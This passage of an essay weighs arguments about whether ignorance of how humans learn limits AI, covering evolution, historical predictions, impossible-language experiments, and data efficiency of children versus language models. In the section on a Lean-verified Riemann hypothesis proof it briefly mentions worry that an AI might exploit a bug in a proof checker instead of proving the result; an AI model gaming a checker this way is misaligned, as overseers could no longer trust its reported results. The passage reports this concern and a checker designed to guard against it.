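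The decades of unsuccessful research are still evidence if the search had a good chance of success. The probability of 0.3 in the illustrative calculation rests on the assumption that researchers would probably have found an easy method by now. Kokotajlo's sketch supports this assumption on the grounds that nothing suggests efficient learning requires a network as large as a brain, so researchers could have discovered it in small ones. But if it does require very large networks, the earlier research would have failed whether the method was easy or hard, and the failure would be only weak evidence that it is hard.

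### What evolution proves about builders

The denying argument rests on the unstated premise that nobody can build a human-level learner without knowing how humans learn. Evolution challenges the common sense behind this premise, because it produced human learners without any knowledge of how they learn. Guerzhoy used this fact against claims that building such a learner is intractable, and others have used it to argue that engineers will succeed.

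*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two such arguments. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do this, people probably can too before long. He concluded that people will probably produce human-level AI before long.

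Shulman and Bostrom find that the second step depends on two further premises. The first is that producing human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution. The second is that what was not extraordinarily hard for evolution will not be extremely difficult for engineers. This second premise needs some independent reason for optimism about engineers, because evolution does not provide one.

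The first premise has a subtler problem. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one such planet in 10^1000, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. On one way of treating the observation that it evolved here, the probability of that observation is 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation is no evidence of how hard it was.

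Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right treatment. Under one rival theory, the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, and therefore for the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom also consider when important steps in evolution occurred and which abilities evolved more than once, and find that this evidence rules out many, but not all, of the specific ways in which intelligence could be very hard to evolve. They conclude that the evolutionary argument should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

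Even so, engineers may not have enough computing power to repeat what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any time. With a simple model that uses 1,000 arithmetic operations per neuron per second, simulating a billion years of this activity in one year would take about 10^37 operations a second. The most powerful supercomputer they cited managed 10^16. Engineers could skip much of evolution's work, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

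If the mind is entirely physical, the existence of human learners therefore shows only that a physical system can learn as well as a human and that a process without any understanding, such as evolution, can produce one. Language models are a more direct example of building without understanding, since engineers produced their impressive abilities without first explaining them.

### Building before understanding

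People who expect human-level AI to take centuries sometimes reason that neuroscientists will need that long to understand the brain. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks they are answering the wrong question. In *Steve Byrnes*, an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, he distinguishes the time needed to understand the brain completely from the time needed to understand it well enough to build brain-like AGI.

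*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives examples of how much easier it can be to build something than to understand it. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit that worked, but he had no explanation of how. The circuit had just 37 logic gates and did something that seemed impossible with so few. It used its components in strange ways and worked differently on chips that were supposed to be identical.

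In lobsters and other crustaceans, about thirty neurons drive the rhythmic movements of the stomach. Scientists have mapped the connections and studied the cells for decades, but still cannot fully explain how the rhythm arises. Yet a programmer who only wants a rhythm can produce one with a single line of code. Byrnes concludes that a mechanism may be very complicated even though the useful thing it does is simple. He expects the same of the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system. He argues that if a feature of the neocortex improves learning, there should be an understandable reason, and engineers could use that reason without copying the cells.

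Byrnes is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he associates with instincts. An instinct might have helped human ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, and there would be no simple explanation for why it exists. This matters less if AI does not need human instincts, but he thinks they may be important for making AI safe.

Byrnes's lobster example makes his case look easier than it is. The lobster's neurons produce a rhythm that is easy to observe, so the programmer knows what to write. Researchers do not yet fully know what procedure the brain carries out when humans learn, and they may not find an intelligible answer soon even if one exists. Byrnes expects a vague understanding to develop into AGI within a few decades, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". Even if his forecast is wrong, his distinction is sound, because researchers can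 find useful principles without explaining every neuron.

### The permitting argument under the same test

The crudest form of the permitting argument is that machines can match human learning because nobody has proved that they can't. Hahn and colleagues give the textbook example of this reasoning, which is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. They also show that such reasoning is sometimes good. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If all the other staff have replied, and those who can't come have said so, Smith is probably coming. If nobody has replied yet, the report isn't evidence that he is.

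In their second experiment, 72 students rated arguments of this form 3.4 out of 10 on average. The average rose to 6.2 for the argument that a book was on the library shelf because the electronic catalogue did not list it as absent. A library catalogue is fairly complete, so a missing entry is informative.

Mathematicians are far from having proved everything that is true about human learning. Since nobody can describe human behaviour mathematically, they would probably have no proof that machines can't match people even if that were true. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the probability of having no proof is 0.95 if machines can't match people. If they can, it is 1, since nobody can validly prove something false. Someone who started out 50% confident that machines can match people should then move to 1 / (1 + 0.95), or about 51%. The missing proof is as weak a reason for optimism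 as the missing explanation of human learning is for pessimism.

The existence of human learners is a much better reason to think human-level learning is possible in principle than the lack of a proof that it's impossible. The lack of a proof is even less useful for judging what engineers can do at a reasonable cost or by a certain date. Nobody has proved that fusion plants can't produce cheap electricity, for example, but an investor would want more evidence than that before investing.

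The milder form of the permitting argument, that nobody may assert a limit until somebody knows how humans learn, is wrong because evidence for a limit can come from elsewhere. The failed-search calculation raised the probability that a necessary property is hard to find from 50% to 75% without using any theory of the brain. A sceptic with evidence of that kind can claim that a practical limit is probable, though not that it is certain or permanent.

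Some of the dispute is about who has to produce the evidence. Hinton recalls that John Locke used "argument from ignorance" in 1690 to mean the tactic of demanding that an opponent either accept a proof or offer a better one. Optimists use a similar tactic when they challenge sceptics to prove that human-level AI is impossible, and sceptics use it when they demand a design. An opponent who cannot meet the demand may lose the debate, but the probability that such a machine is feasible still depends on the evidence.

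Hinton also separates what it is prudent to do from what it is reasonable to believe. Someone who does not know whether a gun is loaded should treat it as loaded, because a mistake could kill somebody. But the need for caution does not make the gun any more likely to be loaded.

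## Comparing the claim with earlier predictions

Before anyone had built a computer, people were already predicting what machines would never do. Since the 1950s, others have predicted thinking machines within a decade or two. Both groups have sometimes been badly wrong. An old mistake is evidence about a new claim only if the two rest on similar reasons and cover similar systems, so it helps to know what each person predicted, why, and what happened.

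### Turing's replies to the sceptics

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Guerzhoy classes this as a claim that no computer could produce certain outputs. Turing (1950) read it more generously. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to credit the machine with originality, which is different from saying that it could never have any. Babbage's design was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

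Turing also proposed building machines that learn, and wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This describes the people who train today's neural networks well. Lovelace's remark still applies to the rule they write for changing the weights, but not to the abilities a network acquires through training.

Turing then took up what he called arguments from disabilities, which are claims that nobody will ever make a machine do X. His examples of X included learning from experience, using words properly, doing something really new, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream. People usually gave no reason for these claims. Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job, much as English children may decide that everybody speaks English and that learning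 French is silly. He thought many of these machines' limits came from a lack of storage, since a capacity of even a thousand digits had been rare until recently.

This diagnosis has held up well, since machines with vastly more storage now learn from data and use words fluently. Whether a machine could enjoy strawberries depends on whether it could have feelings, and no performance test has settled that question.

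Turing's own forecast was less accurate. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling a computer with about 10^9 binary digits of storage from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. No program met this standard in 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a persona, identified the person correctly 27% of the time. Turing's standard was therefore met about 25 years later than he expected, and the language models that do well in such tests use thousands of times as much storage as he predicted.

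### Simon's forecasts and Dreyfus's reply

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet talk in Pittsburgh to operations researchers. He had written it with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) quotes a further prediction that in a "visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

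Simon and Newell had some grounds for optimism, because they had already helped write a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. But IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, thirty years after their deadline. The 1965 forecast failed too, since there is still plenty of work that only people can do four decades after its deadline.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research institute RAND. He named three human forms of information processing that he thought digital programs lacked. People have a "fringe consciousness" of things they are not attending to, they distinguish the essential from the accidental, and they tolerate ambiguity. He concluded that programmers could deal with only two of four types of intelligent activity. The other two, which included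 difficult games such as chess and the use of ordinary language, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was "the little-understood human brain".

Dreyfus's prediction is probably the closest of the famous ones to the argument that not knowing how humans learn limits what artificial systems can do, although he gave reasons beyond our ignorance of the brain. He also identified a real weakness in his opponents' reasoning. They had assumed from early successes that harder intellectual tasks differed from easy ones only in complexity.

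Dreyfus was right that progress would be slow, but wrong about what chess requires. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him, and he complained that he had never said a computer would not play chess. Deep Blue later won by examining roughly 200 million positions a second, with nothing resembling fringe consciousness. His argument held up better for language. Programs built from explicit rules never handled ordinary conversation well, and the neural networks that eventually did don't store their knowledge as explicit rules. But these networks run on digital computers. A defender of Dreyfus could call a neural network a different sort of computer implemented in software, but would then have to give up his claim about digital machines.

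Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none would. If that is a fair account of Dreyfus's reasoning, Dreyfus was arguing from ignorance and Papert was right to reject the argument. But Papert's objection did not support Simon's dates.

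### *Perceptrons* and the limits of a theorem

Papert was soon at the centre of a different dispute. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Marvin Minsky proved that simple neural networks with one layer of adjustable weights cannot compute certain functions. The smallest example involves a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one input is 1. Then:

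- it must switch on for either input alone, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*;
- it must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* ≥ 0;
- it must stay off when both inputs are 1, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The first line implies that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. This contradicts the last line, so the required weights do not exist and training cannot find them.

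An extra layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and a third can switch on when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that such networks could compute more, but nobody had a good general way to train them. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending their study to many layers would be "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject it.

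Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with extra layers, including on the task above. Guerzhoy separates the theorem about what a single layer can represent from the broader claim that networks with several layers would need impractical resources for more complex functions. The theorem is still true, but the broader claim had no proof, and deep learning has refuted it for many useful tasks.

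### Chomsky and the impossible languages

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) made the best-known recent claim of this sort in the *New York Times*. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, they wrote that differences between machine learning programs and human minds give the programs "ineradicable defects". They allowed that machines might one day surpass human brains, but held that this "cannot" happen while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. Their main reason was that such programs predict without explaining, and so cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. They also argued that children have an innate "universal grammar", which limits the languages they can learn, whereas programs like ChatGPT have no such limit and learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".

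That last claim is testable. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 language models from scratch on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some versions, at random or by a fixed rule, and reversed all or part of the sentence in others. A third group used a counting rule of a kind that linguists think no human language has. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", with the marker for a singular verb four words after the verb. In the control version for this group, the marker came directly after the verb.

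The team trained five models on each language and measured their perplexity on 10,000 test sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among, so a model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The models learned ordinary English best. They did worst on random shuffles and next worst on shuffles that followed a different fixed rule for each sentence length. The gap from English was much smaller for the reversed languages and tiny for the counting ones. A closer test showed that the models had learned to expect the marker four words after the verb, though less reliably than directly after it.

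Kallini and colleagues concluded that their results strongly challenged Chomsky's claim. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that any learner would find the shuffled languages hard, because a random shuffle has no word order to learn and a separate shuffle for every sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They give more weight to the finding that the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

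Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects to the counting test. To turn "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" into a question, an English speaker uses the sentence's structure to find the second "will" and moves it to the front. A counting rule such as "move the eighth word" would not work in general. Linguists say that people readily learn to link distant words by structure but not by counting. Kallini and colleagues compared a marker four words away with a marker no words away, so the models may have had trouble with distance rather than counting.

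Later experiments have not settled the matter. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied six alterations to nine languages and found that GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. They acknowledge preparing their text and training their models somewhat differently than in the earlier experiments. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) supports Kallini and colleagues' finding on GPT-2 but reports that an older type of network performs differently. The answer may therefore depend on the network's design as well as the language.

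Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested larger models. For one with 14 billion weights, counting words raised perplexity by only 1.2% and partial reversal by 2.9%, compared with 32.9% and 9.9% for GPT-2. Fixed shuffles that depended on sentence length still raised it by 17%. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to size. But the larger models had already learned ordinary languages before fine-tuning, so the models may have learned to decode altered English rather than a new language. Within one family of models, increasing the number of weights from 0.5 billion to 14 billion reduced the effect of counting words only from 2.2% to 1.2%.

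The claim of "equal facility" is therefore false if it covers every impossible language, and disputed if it covers only the more interesting ones. A deeper problem is that linguists still have no solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar, according to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025).

Settling this dispute would show whether machines learn as humans do, but not whether they can perform as well as humans. A machine that could learn every human language, and some that are impossible for humans to learn, could do more than a child. Chomsky and colleagues therefore need a further argument to establish a limit on performance.

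### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The Riemann hypothesis has many consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

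The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs checked the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors.

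Joachim Breitner had written one of the checkers, con-leche, shortly before. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he recalls that some people had begun to worry that an AI might exploit a bug in a checker instead of finding a proof. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

Nobody used a theory of human learning to obtain this result, and it refutes several old claims. If Lovelace's remark described a permanent limit, someone would have had to order the machine to carry out the steps of the proof, but nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis. The result also refutes the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. Alpöge attributes much of the work to Claude, which counts against the objection a sceptic might raise, that the originality was Alpöge's. Turing also answered this kind of objection, by asking who can be certain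 that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching.

Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious", and that such programs lacked the ability to establish what could not be the case. A checked proof is neither superficial nor dubious, and it does establish what could not be the case, here a zero in the wrong place.

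Other claims are consistent with the proof. Claude learned from far more text than any mathematician could read, so the proof is no evidence that machines learn from as little experience as people. It also does not test LeCun's doubts about learning from text alone, because a system working in Lean can get an exact verdict on each attempt, and a manager or a nurse rarely gets feedback like that. Simon's forecast that machines would do any human job by 1985 was still wrong.

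### How a list of famous predictions misleads

A list like this one is not a fair sample. Suppose 100 sceptics made predictions and 80 of them were right. If later writers remember half of the wrong predictions but only one in twenty of the right ones, the history books will contain ten wrong predictions and four right ones. Readers will think that sceptics are wrong 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Researchers who choose cases for their fame have the same problem. For example, *AI prediction case study 2*, which examines Dreyfus, comes from a paper on the lessons of "famous AI predictions".

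The wording of a prediction also affects how it can fail. One success refutes "machines will never do X", but no number of failures can confirm it. "Machines will eventually do X" can't be refuted by the failures so far. Counting refuted "never" predictions therefore makes sceptics look worse than they were, while counting missed deadlines penalises only the optimists who gave dates.

Judgments of predictions also change with time. Dreyfus declared in 2007 that he had won and that his opponents had given up. In 2020, Conversable Economist still placed the world "some distance" from the future Simon and Newell had predicted. Anyone who judges their theorem forecast now will rate its content more favorably, but not its date.

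People also reinterpret claims once they know the outcome. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. This may have fulfilled Simon and Newell's forecast, 29 years late, but they had not said what counts as an "important" theorem. Admirers of Dreyfus tend to quote his attack on rule-based programs, while critics quote what he wrote about digital computers.

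Dreyfus was largely right that the method he criticised would fail, but wrong that digital computers could not reach the goal, at least for language. Showing that one method will fail does not show that every method will. His mistake is therefore no reason to dismiss present sceptics who doubt only one method, such as LeCun on language models.

### What the scores support

The scores below apply to the claims as people made them, with the outcomes known by December 2026.

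| Prediction | Main reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1843: the Analytical Engine does only what people know how to order | It follows instructions | Fair on the evidence of 1843; wrong as a permanent limit |
| Various people, before 1950: no machine will ever do X | Experience of earlier machines, according to Turing | Wrong for learning, using words and doing something new; unsettled for feelings |
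| Turing, 1950: a computer will do well at imitating a person by about 2000 | Computers are universal and storage will grow | Right, but about 25 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be chess champion by 1967 | Success of early programs | Right, but 30 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem by 1967 | Success of early programs | Right, but decades too early |
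| Simon, 1965: machines will do any human work by 1985 | Success of early programs | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1965: chess and ordinary language need a different sort of computer | Digital programs leave out three human forms of information processing | Wrong about chess and digital computers; largely right about rule-based language programs |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: single-layer networks cannot compute certain functions | Mathematical proof | Right |
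| Readers of *Perceptrons*: neural networks are a dead end | Extending the theorem to other networks | Wrong |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023: language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily | Language models lack a universal grammar | Wrong for random shuffles; disputed for other languages |
| Chomsky and colleagues, 2023: machines cannot surpass human minds while programs like ChatGPT dominate | Such programs do not explain | Open, though one supporting claim has failed |

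These cases are too few and too famous to give a meaningful success rate for sceptics or optimists, so they are more useful for comparing reasons. The only limit that has held without qualification was proved for a specific type of network and a specific task. The sceptics who did worst generalised from the machines of their day, or assumed that a machine would have to do something because people do it. The current argument that machines cannot match human learning because nobody understands how humans learn relies on much the same reasoning, and deserves little more confidence.

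This does not justify optimistic forecasts. Simon and Newell reasoned from a few early successes and misjudged the date by decades. Turing had better arguments but was still wrong by a quarter of a century. These errors do not show that today's forecasts are also too early, because Simon, Newell and Turing were guessing about machines far less powerful than today's.

Chomsky and colleagues also wrote that a child acquires a grammar from "minuscule data", while programs like ChatGPT need hundreds of terabytes. None of the outcomes above tests this claim, but researchers can measure the amounts of data involved.

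## Comparing how much data and computation people and machines need

Researchers can count the words a child hears without knowing how the child learns from them. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year, so a thirteen-year-old has heard between 26 and 91 million. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, or about 140 million by the same age. A round figure of 100 million is close enough for comparison with machines.

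Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Most leading AI companies no longer publish the size of their training sets, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a family of language models it released in 2025. That is roughly 27 trillion words, and

27 trillion / 100 million = 270,000

The model read about 270,000 times as many words as the child heard. The ratio is about a million using the lowest estimate of the words the child heard and about 190,000 using the highest. A child who heard 5 million words a year would need more than 5 million years to hear as many words as the model read.

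Chomsky and colleagues were therefore right that the difference is enormous. But sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level, and Qwen3 and a teenager reach different levels. Qwen3 works in more than a hundred languages and can answer questions about law and medicine, while a teenager can cook a meal and look after a younger brother. To measure efficiency, researchers have to give both learners similar amounts of text or compare how quickly each improves.

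*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares vocabulary learning in children and language models. Frank used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, and trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. In his statistical model of the children, the odds that a child can say a given word rise in proportion to *t*^κ, where *t* is the child's age. If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1.

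Suppose one child in a thousand says a certain word at 12 months. With κ = 1, two in a thousand would say it at 24 months. With κ = 11, the odds would rise by a factor of 2^11, or 2,048, and about two thirds of children would say it. Frank's estimates for the children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, while the equivalent figure for the language models was about 1. The models improved with more text, but each doubling of the text removed only about the same share of the remaining avoidable error as the one before.

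A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank suggests that children learn words faster as they grow partly because their memory and processing improve, and partly because they use the words they know to work out new ones. He cautions that his evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment. The evidence also covers only ordinary training. Once trained, a large model can often use a new word after one example in its prompt, but gaining this ability takes far more text than a child hears.

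### The poverty of the stimulus

Long before language models existed, linguists drew a conclusion about the mind from how little children hear. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in steps, which are roughly these:

1. A child has to find the correct rule of grammar among many candidates.
2. What the child hears is limited and sometimes misleading, and it fails to rule out most of the wrong candidates.
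3. Children reliably find the correct rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.
5. Therefore, children must have built-in biases that are specific to language.

For example, English speakers can shorten "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" when asking who should laugh. Hardly anyone tells children that the second sentence is wrong, yet by about age four they judge such sentences much as adults do.

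The move from step 4 to step 5 is an argument from ignorance. It is convincing only if linguists would probably have found a suitable general-purpose learner if one existed, and until recently they had no powerful ones to test. Step 2 can also be challenged, because sentences that do not illustrate a rule directly may still provide indirect evidence for it.

### Gold's theorem

Gold's theorem of 1967 seemed to supply the proof that step 4 lacks. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. In his model, a learner hears correct sentences from one language, in any order, and every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It has learned the language if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that if a class of languages contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, no single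 learner can learn every language in the class.

A toy example shows why. Language 1 contains only the sentence "ha". Language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", Language 3 adds "ha ha ha", and so on. The infinite language contains every such sentence, however long. A speaker can now defeat any learner:

1. Say "ha" until the learner guesses Language 1. The learner must do so eventually, or it could never learn Language 1.
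2. Say "ha ha" until the learner guesses Language 2.
3. Continue in the same way with longer and longer sentences.

The learner never stops changing its guess. The speaker has been producing a valid sample of the infinite language, so the learner has failed to learn that language.

This proof assumes that the learner must cope with every language in the class and with every order of sentences, including one chosen to mislead. It also assumes that the learner gets no corrections and must get the language exactly right. Gold showed that learners can manage much larger classes if someone also tells them which sentences are incorrect. In 1969 James Horning showed that correct sentences alone can be enough for a broad class of grammars if each sentence occurs with a fixed probability. A learner can then treat a sentence's absence as evidence that it is incorrect. If none of 10,000 sentences contains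 more than three "ha"s, longer sentences are probably not part of the language.

Gold's theorem applies to every learner, so it cannot show that machines are less able than children to learn language. Children do learn to talk, so they must consider a narrower range of languages, have more information than Gold's learner, or learn their language less than exactly. The theorem does not imply that children's inductive bias is specific to language, or that engineers could not give a machine a suitable bias.

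### Testing the argument with language models

Researchers can test step 4 with language models. Yang and colleagues assembled training texts of 10 to 50 million words, about what children encounter by the age of five, and removed the sentences that directly illustrated the rules being tested. They then gave the models pairs of sentences and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the correct one. Random guessing would pick the correct sentence 50% of the time.

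Trained on 10 million words, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, scored 78% on the use of "wanna" and 68% on rules about which parts of a sentence a question word can come from. They scored only 56% on forming yes-or-no questions and 53% on which noun a word like "herself" refers to. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible way to acquire these rules.

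In the same study, a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 77% on "wanna" and 61% on yes-or-no questions, so a model can beat chance on these tests without learning how sentences are structured. The transformers' accuracy on yes-or-no questions did not improve with more text, and was only 52% after 100 million words. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) had found a similar weakness in models trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children. These models tended to form questions using rules based on word order, an error that children rarely make.

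Yang and colleagues also built in preferences that might help, such as paying more attention to recent words early in training. These improved the models' overall grammar but did not consistently help with the rules in the test. GPT-5.4, which learned from vastly more text, scored over 90% on all nine types of sentence. So a neural network can learn these rules, but researchers have not shown that one can learn them as efficiently as a child does.

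The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, encourages researchers to close this gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in one main track and 10 million in the other. About 40% of the first year's training text came from sources intended or suitable for children. Only 5% was speech to children, because researchers had transcribed fewer than 10 million words of it.

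The winners of the first BabyLM competition outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 the best system combined predicting the next word with filling in missing words. The organisers also found that year that entries trained with more computation tended to score better. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules allow a model to go through its text ten times but set no limit on computation. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track, judged on language tasks, was trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese, which should show whether the methods work beyond English.

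These results support Carvalho and Lampinen's point that a learner can acquire a good deal of grammar without innate rules, though children may still have them. Grammar also seems easier for models to learn than meaning or knowledge of the world. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months, and found acceptable progress on grammar but less on the other two.

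### Learning words from one child's camera

Children learn what words mean partly by seeing what people are talking about. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a fairly general neural network could learn this way. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking life in that period. One part of the network processed images and another processed transcribed speech. They trained the network to produce similar internal representations for a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and dissimilar ones for frames and words from different moments.

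Given a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, the network chose the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It also recognised some objects in pictures unlike those in the video, but with only about 35% accuracy. Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, notes that the network had trouble naming objects in unfamiliar scenes.

Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting". The experiment supports this claim for linking common nouns to objects, but it does not show that a model could learn to hold a conversation from the same video. People had also transcribed the speech, so the network did not have to find the words in a stream of sound. And the camera pointed wherever the child turned, so the child had already selected much of the data out of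 curiosity.

### What children have besides words

A newborn child has a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a network usually starts with random weights. But the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, which would fit into 750 megabytes, and only a fraction of it concerns the brain. The text used to train Qwen3 would take up well over 100,000 times as much space. Evolution's contribution must therefore be compact, such as a good learning rule, a helpful inductive bias or an interest in faces. Engineers might find something equivalent, but evolution needed an enormous search to find it.

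People also start most new tasks with years of relevant experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post, describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which players normally finished a simple computer game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer tell a ladder from a monster, players took more than twenty minutes. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent years learning how objects and people move.

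Steve Byrnes, who distinguished building a brain-like system from understanding the brain, replies in the comments that this does not remove the gap. No known general learning program could learn to drive in thirty hours after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds and watching videos. He argues that self-driving car companies would have used such a program if it existed. The post's author answers that it might also need a network too large for a car's computer. Byrnes is still right that nobody has demonstrated one.

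Another possible explanation is that children learn from their senses as well as from words. One commenter estimates that the senses deliver at most about 4 × 10^17 bits in a person's first 20 years. Qwen3's training text comes to roughly 10^15 bits, so by this measure the person receives up to about 400 times as much data as the model. But most of the person's data is repetitive, since one second of looking at a wall is much like the next. Most of it is also visual, and children who are born blind still learn to talk. The volume of sensory data therefore probably does not explain much of the gap.

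The effect of social contact is harder to measure. Children can ask about whatever puzzles them, and adults respond to what they say. Training a model on conversations does not reproduce this, and *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that adding a form of reinforcement learning inspired by child development was not enough either. Nobody has yet raised a machine among people the way a child is raised, which is the experiment that would separate these influences.

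### Computation in a brain and in a training run

Learners use computation as well as data. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can perform. He wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing speed in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

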